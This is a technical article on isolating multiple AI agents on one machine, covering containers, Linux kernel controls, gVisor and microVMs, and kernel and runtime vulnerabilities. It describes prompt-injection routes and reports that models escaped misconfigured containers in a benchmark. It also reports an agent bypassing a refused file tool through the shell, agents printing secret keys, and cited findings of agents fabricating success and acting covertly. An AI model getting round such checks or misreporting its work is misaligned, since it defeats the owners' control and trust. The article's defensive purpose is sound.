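# Security isolation of multiple AI agents running on a single machine

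## What has to be kept apart when several AI agents share a computer?

Security isolation means running programs on a computer so that no program can read or change what belongs to another, or delay its work, except through channels that the owner has opened on purpose. In an AI agent, a language model chooses actions, such as running a command, opening a web page or sending a message, and ordinary code carries them out. People now run several agents at once on one machine, often together with the software that serves the model, so isolating them has become a practical concern. Most of the techniques for doing this are older than the agents. Operating systems have separated users who share a computer since the time-sharing machines of the 1960s, and cloud companies separate customers who share a server. Agents add a new difficulty because their actions depend on the text they read, much of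 which is written by strangers.

### The parts of an agent

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an agent as something that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". The model only takes in and returns text, so it cannot act on files or networks by itself. Ordinary code around the model runs the loop. When an event arrives, such as a message or a timer, the loop assembles a prompt from standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, stored notes and the request, and sends it to the model. If the reply asks for a tool, the loop runs that tool, appends the output to a list of messages and sends the whole list back. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the loop reaches its step limit.

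Tools are programs that take defined arguments and perform actions such as writing a file, searching the web or running a shell command. Memory consists of files that are kept after a session ends and loaded into the prompt in the next one. Credentials are the passwords, tokens and keys that the tools use to act on the user's accounts.

An agent's context, the running list of messages, holds the owner's instructions alongside web pages, emails and tool output, and current models cannot reliably tell instructions from data. Security researchers call it prompt injection when an agent wrongly treats text from such sources as instructions.

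The model often runs in a separate program, called the inference service or model server, which answers requests from agents. The rest of the agent is an ordinary process, usually running under the user's own account, so any command the model produces has that account's permissions. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from this arrangement. Ring 0 is the processor mode in which the core of an operating system runs, and the paper uses the term as a metaphor for an agent that has no lower privilege level for untrusted input.

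### What programs on one machine share

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) describes the minimum needed for one computer to act as several separate ones. A hardware register holds the lowest memory address a program may use and the length of its range, and the hardware checks every memory reference against these two numbers. Only a supervisor program may load that register, and a single bit in the processor marks whether the supervisor is running. An ordinary program can turn the bit on only with an instruction that simultaneously transfers control to the supervisor at a planned entry point.

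Current processors keep the same arrangement, with tables of memory pages in place of that design's one register. The supervisor is now the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network access. The planned entry point is the system call, a program's request to the kernel for an operation such as opening a file.

This gives each agent little more than private memory. Programs under one kernel depend on the same kernel code, so a flaw in it exposes all of them. They share disks, and the kernel decides who may open each file largely by user account, so two agents under one account can normally open each other's files. They also share a network stack, and a server listening on the machine's internal address accepts connections from any local process by default. At the hardware level, they share the processor's caches, small fast memories whose timing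 changes with what other programs have been doing. Many also share the graphics processor (GPU), its memory and its driver.

For all such parts, Saltzer and Schroeder recommend "least common mechanism", which means minimizing what several users share and all depend on, because every shared mechanism is a possible path for information between them.

### Three agents on one workstation

For example, a workstation with one GPU might run three agents. A coding agent edits a repository, runs its tests and installs packages. A mail agent sorts a mailbox and drafts replies, and a research agent reads web pages and writes notes. One local server runs the model for all three. One broker, a trusted process outside the agents, holds the credentials, checks the agents' requests and performs those that the owner's rules permit.

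| Program | Needs | Must never reach |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | A working copy of one repository, compilers, the package registry, the model server | The mailbox, the research notes, the key for publishing code, other machines on the office network |
| Mail agent | Messages and drafts through the broker, a folder for attachments, the model server | The source code, a shell, the open web, the mailbox password itself |
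| Research agent | Public web pages, its own notes folder, the model server | The mailbox, the repository, any credential, other machines on the office network |
| Model server | The GPU, the model's files, requests from the three agents | The agents' files, the internet |
| Broker | The credentials, the owner's rules, a log | Instructions from an agent that would change those rules |

"Reach" covers all three kinds of violation that Saltzer and Schroeder distinguish: unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification, and denial of use. On the workstation, a research agent that reads the mailbox causes unauthorized release. A coding agent that edits the mail agent's stored notes causes unauthorized modification, which is serious because those notes return to the mail agent's prompt at the next session. A runaway test causes denial of use, without touching any secrets, if it fills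 the disk or occupies the GPU while the other two agents wait.

### Three boundaries, and how one fails without another

The prohibitions in the table concern three boundaries. The boundary between agent and host protects the kernel, system settings, the broker and the owner's other files. The boundary between agents protects each agent's files, memory, credentials and share of the machine's resources. The boundary between an agent and the outside world controls which addresses the agent can contact and what it can send there.

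Suppose the coding agent runs in a sandbox that has an open internet connection and hides every host file except the agent's copy of the repository. A hostile package in the project's dependencies can read the source code and upload it without harming the host or the other two agents. Preventing this is the problem of confinement, which Saltzer and Schroeder define as letting a borrowed program use data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

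Suppose the coding agent has no internet access, but all three agents run under one account with one home folder. The coding agent can write a file into the notes folder of the research agent, which does have internet access. Even if the coding agent's network rule works as written, the file's contents can then leave the machine in the research agent's next web request.

A breach between agent and host is worse than a breach of either other boundary, because on an ordinary machine the host's kernel enforces both. An agent that takes over the kernel can read the other agents' memory and rewrite the network rules.

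Pirch and colleagues found the same unevenness when they tested four open-source agents: OpenClaw, a personal assistant that runs on the user's own machine and installs third-party extensions, and three similar agents, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw. They tried 16 attacks, starting each from a clean virtual machine snapshot, and monitored files and connections from inside the kernel so they did not have to rely on the agent's own report. NemoClaw, an Nvidia product that runs all of OpenClaw in a container behind a filtering gateway, stopped credential theft, changes to the agent's own code and requests to arbitrary web addresses. But it did not stop one user from extracting another user's data, or the agent from sending messages to people outside the conversation. Nanobot, a deliberately small agent, blocked all five attacks on host resources once the researchers switched on its optional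 sandbox, but it failed to prevent the same two problems.

The isolation that failed here was between users of one agent, so the result applies to separate agents only by analogy. The study also counted an attack as successful if one of three attempts worked, and it used recommended default settings wherever possible.

### What the isolation has to withstand

Outside text can mislead an honest agent. For example, a stranger who knows only an email address can send a message that imitates a request from the owner, and the mail agent's model may act on it.

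A malicious package or tool runs as ordinary code, so it can do harm without manipulating the model. The coding agent installs packages as part of its job, and assistants such as OpenClaw add "skills", which are bundles of instructions that may include programs. According to Pirch and colleagues, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal documented hundreds of malicious skills in February 2026.

A faulty agent can do damage without an attacker's involvement, by deleting the wrong folder or losing track of a process it started. Li and colleagues tested three command-line coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI. Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running, and none of the three offered a way to limit memory use.

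The last case is an agent that itself looks for a way around a limit. *Towards an Agent Operating System*, a position paper from IBM (Steinder and Franke, 2026), cites research in which capable agents under pressure fabricated success, suppressed evidence of failure or acted covertly. A milder form, which could be called either evasion or persistence, appeared when Li and colleagues asked Gemini CLI to write a file outside its workspace. Its model wrote the file through the shell in all five runs, in four of them after the file tool had refused.

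For the workstation, we assume an attacker who knows the design and source code of everything on it, and who can send mail and publish web pages and packages. The attacker has no account on the machine and no access to the hardware. Pirch and colleagues make much the same assumptions and treat the model as completely untrusted.

Isolation has to work regardless of what the model intends, because the kernel cannot detect intentions. A system call that opens the mailbox is the same whether it was caused by a stranger's email, a hostile package, a bug or the model's own plan. A better model lowers the risk, but most attacks still worked when Pirch and colleagues repeated them on one of the four agents with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5. Some attacks needed rewording, and one did not succeed with GPT-5.5 within the token budget. Steinder and Franke conclude that the infrastructure of such systems must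 enforce safety, rather than leaving it to instructions in a prompt.

However, isolation does not prevent harm that an agent does within its permissions. Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentKernel* that an injected instruction inside a tool's output is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls. An agent that writes false content into a file it is allowed to change breaks no such rule either. The researchers are promoting their own system, which they claim fills this gap, but their observation is right. Isolation can restrict the mail agent to drafts and approved recipients, but it can't stop the agent from writing a foolish draft to an approved recipient.

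### Least privilege, the reference monitor and the trusted computing base

Most of the principles that follow from this threat model had been published by the mid-1970s. Saltzer and Schroeder described least privilege as the rule that every program and user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". The mail agent gets no shell because it doesn't need one to sort mail. The rule limits the damage from an accident and shortens the investigation afterwards, since fewer programs could have misused any given privilege.

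They pair it with fail-safe defaults, which deny access unless it is explicitly permitted. They reason that an error in a list of permissions usually blocks something legitimate, so somebody complains, while an error in a list of prohibitions lets something through and may go unnoticed in normal use.

Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. Steinder and Franke observe that if an agent discovers and calls services as it reasons about a task, its permissions cannot be declared at deployment. On the workstation, this is a bigger problem for the research agent than for the coding agent, because the owner can list in an afternoon what the coding agent needs, but nobody can predict which web pages next week's research question will require.

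Somebody or something must then enforce the permissions. US Air Force planners described the component for this in 1972, for computers whose users held different security clearances and might write hostile programs. A reference monitor checks every reference a program makes to data, devices or other programs against a list of what that program may do. It has to meet three conditions:

- Every access invokes it. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and need the same scrutiny.
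- The programs that it governs cannot tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Li and colleagues assess current agent defences against these three conditions. Rules in the system prompt, such as an instruction to stay in one folder, meet none of them. The model may ignore the rule, injected text arrives in the same input and can override it, and nobody can verify how a neural network will interpret either. Host sandboxes meet all three in their audit. Even a check outside the model covers only the access path it is placed on. Gemini CLI, for example, blocked the file tool but left the shell open.

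A security control that runs outside the model can still run inside the agent's process. Zou and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, whose policy engine runs in the same process as the agents it governs. If hostile code gets into that process, no kernel boundary separates it from the policy.

The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a security guarantee to hold. The US Defense Department's criteria for evaluating secure systems spread the term and note that everything outside the base may misbehave without breaking the guarantee. If the guarantee is that the coding agent cannot read the mailbox, the base includes the processor, the firmware, the kernel and the broker. It also includes the model server once mail text passes through it, because a server that mixed up two requests would give one agent the other's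 data. The agents, their tools and the model's judgement are outside the base.

Confidence in the trusted computing base falls as it grows. Li and colleagues cite seL4, a very small kernel, as evidence that a real kernel can be shown to be correct. Nobody has shown this for the Linux kernel, which runs to tens of millions of lines.

### What agent systems lack beside operating systems

Both groups of researchers compare agents with operating systems, but they match the parts differently. Pirch and colleagues treat the model as the untrusted user, the agent's runtime as the kernel, tools as system calls and the context as memory. They checked their four agents for nine classic protections and found most of the protections absent or partial. None of the four agents had process isolation.

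Li and colleagues listed 116 mechanisms, starting from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 carry over to agents intact, and 65 are missing, including privilege separation, quotas and an audit log that the agent cannot edit. Another 26 exist in a weakened form, where protection depends on the model's compliance or on a check that can be bypassed by another path. The team based most of these classifications on documentation and design. It tested 25 mechanisms on three products, using a single model, and reclassified two.

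Two of the tests apply directly to several agents running under one account. In all 45 runs of the first, a sub-agent (a helper that an agent starts for part of a task) had the same ability to write outside the workspace as its parent, so delegating work did not reduce write access. The second showed that under all three products, a process could read the environment variables of another process belonging to the same user, where programs often keep keys. When the researchers asked for such a key, Codex CLI's agent printed it in all five runs and Claude Code's in four of five. Gemini CLI's model masked the key every time, although the product had allowed the read. If the mail agent on the workstation kept its mailbox token in an environment variable, the coding agent could read it without breaking any rule.

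The shared context is the hardest part to isolate from outside. In an operating system, programs that run one after another cannot read each other's memory and exchange data only through explicit channels. In all four agents that Pirch and colleagues examined, successive tools leave their results in the same context, so one tool's output can influence how the next is used. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only the data it needs, and labelling text by origin, but found no agent that deliberately did so. Li and colleagues treat the context as part of the processor and leave it out of their map.

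On either view, the kernel handles an agent as one process holding a block of text. A single agent that handled mail, code and research would mix all three in one context, and even the strictest sandbox around it would not separate them. With three agents and three contexts, the kernel can separate them using measures such as private views of the file system and filters on system calls. This separation protects less if the agents pass injected text to each other in their messages. Zou and colleagues describe a scenario in which a comment planted on a proposed code change enters a reviewing agent's summary, and a second agent relies on that summary and deploys malicious code.

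## How do containers separate agents under one kernel?

The simplest way to separate programs under one kernel is to run each under its own user account. On Linux, every process has a numeric user ID, and every file has an owner and separate permissions for the owner, a group and everyone else. If the workstation's owner creates one account per agent and closes each home folder to the others, the kernel blocks the coding agent from opening the mail agent's notes. Separate accounts also stop the leak of keys through environment variables that Li and colleagues found.

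User accounts alone don't fully separate agents. Any user can normally list every process on the machine together with its command line, which sometimes contains a password. Every user can also access many files outside the home folders, the temporary folder, and any server that listens on the machine's internal address and doesn't require a password. Set-user-ID programs run with the rights of their owner instead of those of the user who started them. The owner is often root, the administrator's account, so a flaw in one such program can give any user administrator rights. An account by itself also doesn't limit memory or processor time.

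A container closes most of these gaps. The kernel treats it only as a group of ordinary processes that started under several restrictions. Each restriction is a separate mechanism that someone can misconfigure or leave out.

### From image to first command

The owner starts the coding agent's container through a container engine such as Docker or Podman. The engine unpacks an image, a packaged file system that holds the compiler, libraries and the agent's program. It then passes a configuration to a smaller program called the runtime, usually runc, which has the kernel apply each restriction and then replaces itself with the agent's first command. The order varies a little, but all the restrictions must be in place before that command runs, because every process the agent starts later inherits them.

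The runtime begins by setting up namespaces, which give a group of processes its own version of a system resource that all processes would otherwise share. Linux has eight kinds. The mount namespace determines which files and folders exist for the agent. The process-ID namespace gives the agent its own list of processes, so the coding agent cannot list or signal the mail agent's processes. A new network namespace contains only an internal (loopback) interface, which is off at first, and the IPC namespace separates shared memory and message queues. Three other kinds give the container its own host name, clocks and view of its control group, but do less to protect secrets.

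The eighth, the user namespace, maps user IDs inside the container to different ones on the host. The coding agent's container might map its IDs 0–65,535 to host IDs 100,000–165,535, and the mail agent's container might map the same IDs to 165,536–231,071. A process running as root inside the coding container is then host user 100,000, an unprivileged user. The ranges must not overlap, but some engines apply one mapping to all their containers, so root in one container is the same host user as root in another.

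The runtime also places the container in a control group, which limits its memory and processor time. It makes the image's files the root of the agent's file system and mounts them read-only. The agent can write only to the working copy of the repository and a scratch folder, so a hostile package cannot replace the compiler that the next session will use.

Linux divides the powers of root into about forty capabilities. CAP_NET_ADMIN covers network configuration, for example, and CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting file systems and many other administrative tasks. An agent that edits code and runs tests normally needs none of them, so the runtime can drop them all. The no_new_privs flag then prevents the agent from gaining privileges by running a set-user-ID program.

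Seccomp, short for secure computing, filters system calls. The runtime gives the kernel a small program to run whenever the agent makes a call. This program can allow the call, refuse it or end the process, and the agent cannot remove it. The original 2005 version allowed only calls to read, write, exit and return from a signal handler. No compiler could run under that rule, so container engines use a long list of permitted calls and block mainly administrative ones, such as loading code into the kernel. The filter can check which call the agent makes and the plain numbers passed with it, but it cannot read text stored elsewhere in memory, such as a file path. It therefore cannot distinguish opening the mailbox from opening a source file.

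### Rules about files

Linux security modules, which are additional checks inside the kernel, can make that distinction. One of them, Landlock, lets an ordinary program restrict itself without an administrator's help. According to the kernel's documentation, *Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), a rule names a folder and the actions permitted beneath it. A launcher for the coding agent could permit reading files and running programs under /usr, reading and writing files under /work, and nothing else. The agent's process can add rules, in up to 16 layers, but can never remove one. An access succeeds only if every layer and the ordinary file permissions allow it.

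Three details can leave such a sandbox weaker than it looks:

- A set of Landlock rules denies by default only the types of action that it lists. With one exception, to do with moving files between folders, a type that the programmer forgot to list stays open.
- The sample code in the documentation drops any rule that an older kernel does not support, and continues without a sandbox if the kernel has no Landlock at all. That is reasonable for a photo viewer, which should keep working on old systems. A launcher for untrusted agents should refuse to start instead.
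- Containers often use OverlayFS, which combines read-only and writable layers into one merged folder. A rule on one of the layers does not restrict the merged folder, so the rules have to name the paths that the agent itself uses.

Landlock also cannot yet restrict some actions on files, such as changing their permissions. Two older modules, AppArmor and SELinux, apply rules that an administrator sets for the whole system. With SELinux, a container engine can give each container its own label, and the kernel blocks a container from opening files that carry another container's label.

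### One file read and one network connection

The mail agent keeps its notes on the host in /srv/mail. When a hostile package in the coding agent's container tries to open them, the seccomp filter allows the system call because compilers constantly open files. The kernel then looks up the path in the coding agent's mount namespace. If the container is configured correctly, /srv/mail doesn't exist there, so the kernel returns an error and the attempt fails.

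The remaining checks matter when somebody makes a mistake, such as mounting all of /srv into the coding container to share a data set. The lookup then succeeds, and the kernel compares user IDs. Only the owner may read the notes. The owner is a host user in the mail container's range, but the package runs as a host user in the coding container's range, so the kernel denies access. Root inside the coding container is also denied access, because the capability that overrides file permissions works only on files whose owner is included in that container's user namespace.

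If the two containers use the same ID mapping and both agents run as root, the ID check passes as well. Only a Landlock rule or an SELinux label can then stop the read. Control groups and the read-only root file system don't affect it, and dropping capabilities doesn't stop a process that has the owner's ID.

The kernel makes most of these checks when a program opens a file and does not repeat them on later reads. Salaün notes that files opened before a process enters its sandbox are exempt from Landlock's rules. A launcher should therefore close everything it has open before it starts an agent.

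The same mechanisms affect network connections differently. For example, the mail agent might run a small server on port 8025 of the internal address to preview attachments. If only separate accounts divided the agents, the coding agent could connect to that server because, unlike a file, a network port has no owner or permissions. With separate network namespaces, each agent has its own internal address, so the coding agent's attempt reaches its own container and fails because no program there is listening on that port. Seccomp would not have stopped the attempt, since the agent needs connections to fetch packages, but a Landlock rule that omitted port 8025 from the allowed ports would have.

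To give the container access to the package registry, the owner has to add a network interface that leads outside it. Landlock can't limit traffic to a list of approved sites, because Salaün's network rules contain port numbers and no addresses. Permission to use port 443, the standard port for encrypted web traffic, covers nearly every website. A firewall or proxy outside the container has to filter traffic by destination.

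### Dividing 64 GB and 16 cores

Namespaces restrict what an agent can reach, but they do not limit how much of the machine it uses. Control groups do that, although the Linux kernel documentation's *Control Group v2* gives their limits on memory and processor time a default of "max", meaning no limit. The owner of the workstation might divide its 64 GB of memory and 16 processor cores like this:

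| Group | Slow down above | Hard memory limit | Processor limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent | 20 GB | 24 GB | 8 cores |
| Research agent | 14 GB | 16 GB | 4 cores |
| Mail agent | 6 GB | 8 GB | 2 cores |
| Left for the host, broker and model server | | 16 GB | 2 cores |

A faulty test in the coding agent's container starts using another 1 GB of memory every second. At that moment, the coding agent is using 6 GB, the research agent 4 GB, the mail agent 2 GB and everything else 12 GB, which leaves 40 GB free.

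Without limits, the free memory runs out after about 40 seconds. The kernel then reclaims what memory it can from every program, and the whole machine slows down. When it can't reclaim enough, it kills a process, chosen mainly by memory use. That may be the faulty test, but if the test has spread its memory over many small processes, the largest process may be the model server, and killing it stops all three agents.

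With the limits in the table, the coding agent's group reaches 20 GB after 14 seconds. The kernel then slows the group's processes and reclaims memory from them. If use still climbs to 24 GB and the kernel cannot reduce it, the kernel kills a process in that group, so the other agents and the model server keep running, with 22 GB still free. According to the kernel documentation, the accounting is "not completely water-tight" and use can briefly exceed the hard limit, so the owner should not allocate the last gigabyte.

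Processor time behaves differently, because the kernel can take it back within a fraction of a second. Suppose the coding agent's test suite starts 62 busy processes while the other two agents run one each. If the scheduler treats all 64 alike on 16 cores, each process gets a quarter of a core. The coding agent then gets 15.5 cores, and the mail agent runs at a quarter of its normal speed.

With one control group per agent and the default weight of 100 for each, every agent is entitled to a third of the processor time, however many processes it starts. The mail and research agents each get one full core, the most a single process can use, and the coding agent gets the other 14. A hard limit of 8 cores on the coding agent would leave six of those idle. Weights are therefore better for keeping the agents responsive, and hard limits are useful mainly for guaranteeing that some cores stay free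 for the host. The host's own work, which this example leaves out, would lower all these figures slightly.

The groups also help stop an agent, including any background processes it no longer tracks. The owner can kill every process in a group, including any that start during the kill, by writing a single value to the group's control file. A limit on the number of processes stops a program from endlessly starting copies of itself. Disk space needs a separate quota because the memory and processor limits don't cover it.

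### Settings that cancel the boundary

Even together, these mechanisms may protect nothing if the container's configuration lets the agent bypass them. People usually configure containers this way for convenience. For example, a coding agent that builds container images needs a container engine, and the quickest solution is to give it access to the host's.

| Setting | What it gives the agent | Safer alternative |
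|---|---|---|
| Privileged mode | Every capability and the host's devices, without the usual seccomp filter or security-module profile | Drop all capabilities and add back only one that the task has been shown to need, or grant a single device |
| The engine's socket mounted in the container | Control of the engine, which can start a new container with any settings | A broker that accepts one narrow request, such as running the tests in a fixed image, or a separate engine inside a virtual machine |
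| Writable host folders | The ability to change files that programs on the host later run or trust | A separate working copy for the agent, with all other inputs mounted read-only |
| The host's own process or network namespace | A view of every process, or access to every server on the internal address | Separate namespaces and one deliberately shared socket or port |

Programs send commands to the container engine through a special file called a socket. On a standard Docker installation the engine runs as root, so access to the socket amounts to root access to the host. Mounting the socket read-only does not prevent this, because a program can still send commands through it.

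A folder that an agent can write to can be dangerous even if it holds nothing secret. A repository contains build scripts and hooks, which are small programs that version-control tools run automatically. If the owner later builds the project outside the container, whatever the agent wrote into those files runs under the owner's account. The owner should review the agent's changes before any program on the host uses them.

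Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, can reject such configurations automatically. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) recommends the Kubernetes "restricted" security standard for agents, which blocks privileged containers, host namespaces and mounts of host folders. The paper's sample configuration runs generated code as an ordinary user on a read-only root file system. It drops all capabilities, keeps the default seccomp filter, and limits the code to one core and 1 GiB of memory. These settings would suit a single workstation just as well. The paper proposes a design and reports no measurements of attacks or overhead.

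In March 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that, in a test called SandboxEscapeBench, leading models could reliably escape containers with common configuration mistakes. The models solved none of the kernel-level cases, according to Help Net Security's *Breaking out*.

### The kernel beneath every container

Even a correctly configured container runs on the host's kernel. Namespaces, control groups, capabilities, seccomp filters and Landlock rules are code and data inside that kernel, so, as Podala Narasimha writes, a single kernel vulnerability is enough for an escape.

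Each system call that the filter permits runs kernel code with full privileges on input the agent chose. Blocking calls reduces the amount of kernel code an agent can reach, but a coding agent still needs files, memory, processes, locks and network connections. The kernel code that implements these is large, and the other two agents use it too.

Three vulnerabilities made public in 2026 show how much a container's restrictions matter. The Hacker News (2026) describes one in nf_tables, the kernel's packet filter, that let an ordinary local user become root and escape a container (CVE-2026-23111). An inverted check caused the flaw, and the kernel developers fixed it with a one-line change on 5 February.

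Configuring the packet filter requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, which a well-configured container does not have. But as Salaün explains, any process can normally create a new user namespace and hold every capability inside it, even with no_new_privs set. User namespaces protect the host by making a container's root user harmless outside the container, but they also expose kernel code that only administrators could once reach. The best compromise is for the runtime to create one user namespace for the agent and then prevent the agent from creating more. A seccomp filter can do this, as can the newest version of Landlock if its rules cover both namespaces and capabilities.

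Copy Fail (CVE-2026-31431) was a flaw in an interface that lets programs use the kernel's encryption functions. According to UCLA's *Linux Kernel Local Privilege Escalation Vulnerability (Copy Fail)*, it affected most Linux distributions released since 2017 and allowed any local user to become root. Few programs need the interface, so blocking it with a seccomp filter would have protected the host with little disruption.

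Linuxiac's *15-Year-Old Linux Kernel GhostLock Flaw Lets Local Users Gain Root* places GhostLock (CVE-2026-43499) in the kernel code that lets threads wait for one another, which almost every modern program uses. An attacker inside a container could exploit it without any special capability and take over the host. In July, Linuxiac found no general workaround, only the patched kernel.

### Flaws in the runtime

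The runtime is shared code too, and it has broad powers on the host while it builds a container. In November 2025, the maintainers of the runc runtime disclosed three serious flaws (CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881) in an advisory on Openwall's security mailing list (Openwall, 2025). All three let a container write to kernel control files that runc was supposed to protect, which could lead to a full escape.

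CNCF's *runc container breakout vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that an attacker must start a container with custom mount settings to exploit the flaws. These settings can also come from an image's build recipe. The coding agent on the workstation should therefore not choose mounts or build images with the host's engine, even through a broker.

An update to runc fixed the three flaws. AhnLab's *RUNC Security Update Advisory* lists 1.2.7, 1.3.2 and 1.4.0-rc.2 as the last affected versions in their series. Ubuntu's *USN-7851-1* (2025) attributes one of the flaws to an incomplete fix for a 2019 vulnerability, so even old, supposedly fixed vulnerabilities may be worth rechecking.

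### How quickly the fixes arrive

Containers share a kernel whatever their settings, so their safety depends on how soon the owner installs patches. According to UCLA, a researcher reported the Copy Fail flaw to the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, developers committed a fix on 1 April, and the flaw became public on 29 April. A working exploit was online within 24 hours of the disclosure. Some distributions had updated packages ready by then, but others did not.

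Linux distributions patched GhostLock just as unevenly. When Linuxiac wrote about it, Debian had fixed its supported kernels, several older Ubuntu releases were still vulnerable or waiting for a fix, and Amazon Linux had no fix. Linuxiac advises comparing the running kernel's version with the one in the distribution's security tracker. An updated kernel normally takes effect only after a restart, which is easy to put off when agents are running overnight.

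The number of such flaws has grown. UW–Madison's *Linux Kernel Privilege Escalation to Root Vulnerabilities Tracker* listed nine entries by early July 2026. All nine had public exploit code and a patch, and attackers were already using two of them, Copy Fail and Bad Epoll. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* reports 5,976 published kernel vulnerabilities for the year up to about the end of September. It also quotes the security company Depthfirst, which says "Containers are no longer a security boundary" and recommends microVMs, small virtual machines with their own kernels.

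The total overstates the danger, because the kernel's developers assign a CVE number to almost any bug that might affect security, and most of these bugs give nobody root access. Depthfirst also sells AI-powered security, so it benefits when people are alarmed. Still, one of the flaws in the Cybernews article supports the concern about AI. An automated system from the company XBOW found a way to get root access through code written for IBM mainframes, which few people had examined. Recent kernels also run this code on ordinary computers. Exploiting the flaw requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, so a container without that capability was safe from it even before the July patch.

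Some flaws can crash the machine without giving anyone access to it. TecAdmin's *CVE-2026-99312 KVM Escape & NoisyTCP CVE-2026-99288*, an article on a tutorial site, describes a bug that lets a remote sender crash some Linux machines through any open TCP port. Because containers share the kernel, a kernel crash ends all of them at once, whatever their memory and processor limits. The workstation can reduce this exposure by refusing connections from outside, since none of its three agents needs them.

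The researchers who found Copy Fail recommended patching shared servers, container clusters and automated build machines first, and single-user workstations later, according to Help Net Security's *Nine-year-old Linux kernel flaw enables reliable local privilege escalation (CVE-2026-31431)* (2026). A workstation with a coding agent belongs in the first group because, although it may have only one human user, it runs packages written by strangers every day.

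## When does an agent need its own kernel?

Fast patching gives attackers less time to exploit a kernel flaw, but a hostile package in the coding agent's container still sends its system calls to the host's kernel. The owner can put a second kernel between the container and the host. The second kernel then receives the agent's calls and sends the host only its own, narrower requests.

gVisor, an open-source project from Google, does this with a user-space kernel, an ordinary program that answers most system calls itself. A microVM does it with a complete Linux kernel of its own and only a few virtual devices. Amazon's Firecracker and the open-source project Kata Containers are the best-known software for running microVMs.

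### A system call inside gVisor

According to the gVisor project's introduction for security researchers, gVisor's main program, the Sentry, reimplements Linux's system calls, memory management, file systems, networking and process management in Go. The Sentry never passes an agent's call through to the host, so a kernel feature that nobody has rewritten for the Sentry isn't available inside the sandbox.

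gVisor first has to catch each call. By default it uses seccomp, in this case to redirect system calls to the Sentry instead of filtering them. It can also use KVM, the part of the Linux kernel that runs virtual machines. gVisor's *Platform Guide* recommends KVM on a physical machine, and the default method inside a virtual machine or on hardware without virtualisation support.

Some calls end in the Sentry. When a test program asks for its process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table and answers without involving the host. Opening a source file takes more steps:

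1. The coding agent's compiler asks to open the file. gVisor catches the call and hands it to the Sentry, which finds that the path belongs to a folder from outside the sandbox.
2. The Sentry cannot open the file, because its own view of the host's file system is empty and its seccomp filter forbids opening files. It sends the request to the Gofer, a separate host process that starts with each container.
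3. The Gofer can see the folders that the owner mapped into the sandbox. It opens the file and returns a file descriptor, which is a handle to that one open file.
4. When the compiler reads the file, the Sentry reads from the descriptor with a host call of its own and gives the compiler the data.

A hostile package that tries to read the mail agent's notes gets an error, because the owner never mapped /srv/mail into this sandbox. For network traffic, the Sentry builds packets in its own network stack and exchanges them with the host through a virtual network device, so the agent's socket calls never reach the host's kernel.

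gVisor's *Security Model* mentions two settings that relax these rules. One, called directfs, lets the Sentry open files itself, and host networking lets it create sockets on the host. Anyone who relies on gVisor should know whether either is on.

To escape, an attacker has to take over the Sentry and then find a flaw in the host's kernel that the Sentry's permitted calls can reach. Those calls still include the one that makes threads wait for each other, and GhostLock was found in that area of the kernel. The agent can no longer choose that call's arguments, so a flaw like GhostLock should be much harder to exploit, but the host still needs the patch.

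gVisor also leaves several jobs to the host. The container engine has to start the agent under gVisor in the first place, and a flaw or a wrong setting in the engine could start an ordinary container instead. The host's control groups must limit memory and processor time, and its network rules must limit destinations. The agent's code runs directly on the processor, so gVisor doesn't stop attacks that infer secrets from the processor's timing. Two agents in one sandbox share one Sentry, so each agent needs its own.

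### The same call inside a microVM

In a microVM, the compiler's call goes to a real Linux kernel, called the guest kernel, which looks up the path in its own file system on a virtual disk. If the file's contents are already in the guest's memory, the call never leaves the virtual machine.

Otherwise the guest kernel requests numbered blocks from the virtual disk. This causes a VM exit, in which the processor stops running the guest and switches to KVM in the host's kernel. KVM passes the request to the virtual machine monitor, a host process that emulates the disk. The monitor reads the blocks from the disk image, an ordinary file on the host, and places them in the guest's memory. The host receives only block numbers, not the path of the file the compiler is reading, so it never looks up a guest path such as /srv/mail in its own filesystem.

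Firecracker is such a monitor. *Tracekit Box* (2026), which describes a system for running agents in microVMs, uses it because it emulates few devices and supports vsock, a direct connection between guest and host on which the host offers only selected channels. Kata Containers runs ordinary container images, each in a lightweight virtual machine, so it works with existing container tools. Kata can use several monitors, including Firecracker and the much larger QEMU, so the amount of code protecting the host depends on which one it uses.

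According to *Tide* (2026), cloud platforms usually put the workspace, the tools' processes and the program that runs the agent's loop inside the microVM. The model runs elsewhere. The owner then has to get the results out of the microVM. With a disk image, somebody has to copy the files to the host afterwards. With a shared folder, changes appear on the host at once, but a host process must answer file requests from an untrusted guest, and the danger of writable host folders returns.

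The host's kernel also remains exposed through KVM. gVisor's developers point out that KVM's emulation of some devices can be more complex than a simple system call, and that the monitor often runs without its own sandbox. They are defending their own design, but hypervisors do have such flaws, and an attacker who takes over an unsandboxed monitor has all of its privileges on the host. The owner therefore has to patch the host's kernel, the monitor and its libraries, and remove virtual devices that the agent doesn't need.

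A flaw in the guest kernel matters less, but it can still give an agent full control of its own virtual machine, which disables any rule enforced inside that machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* lists six main isolation mechanisms around Claude Cowork, the company's desktop agent for office work. Only two are outside the guest kernel, and Anthropic relies on those two if the agent becomes root.

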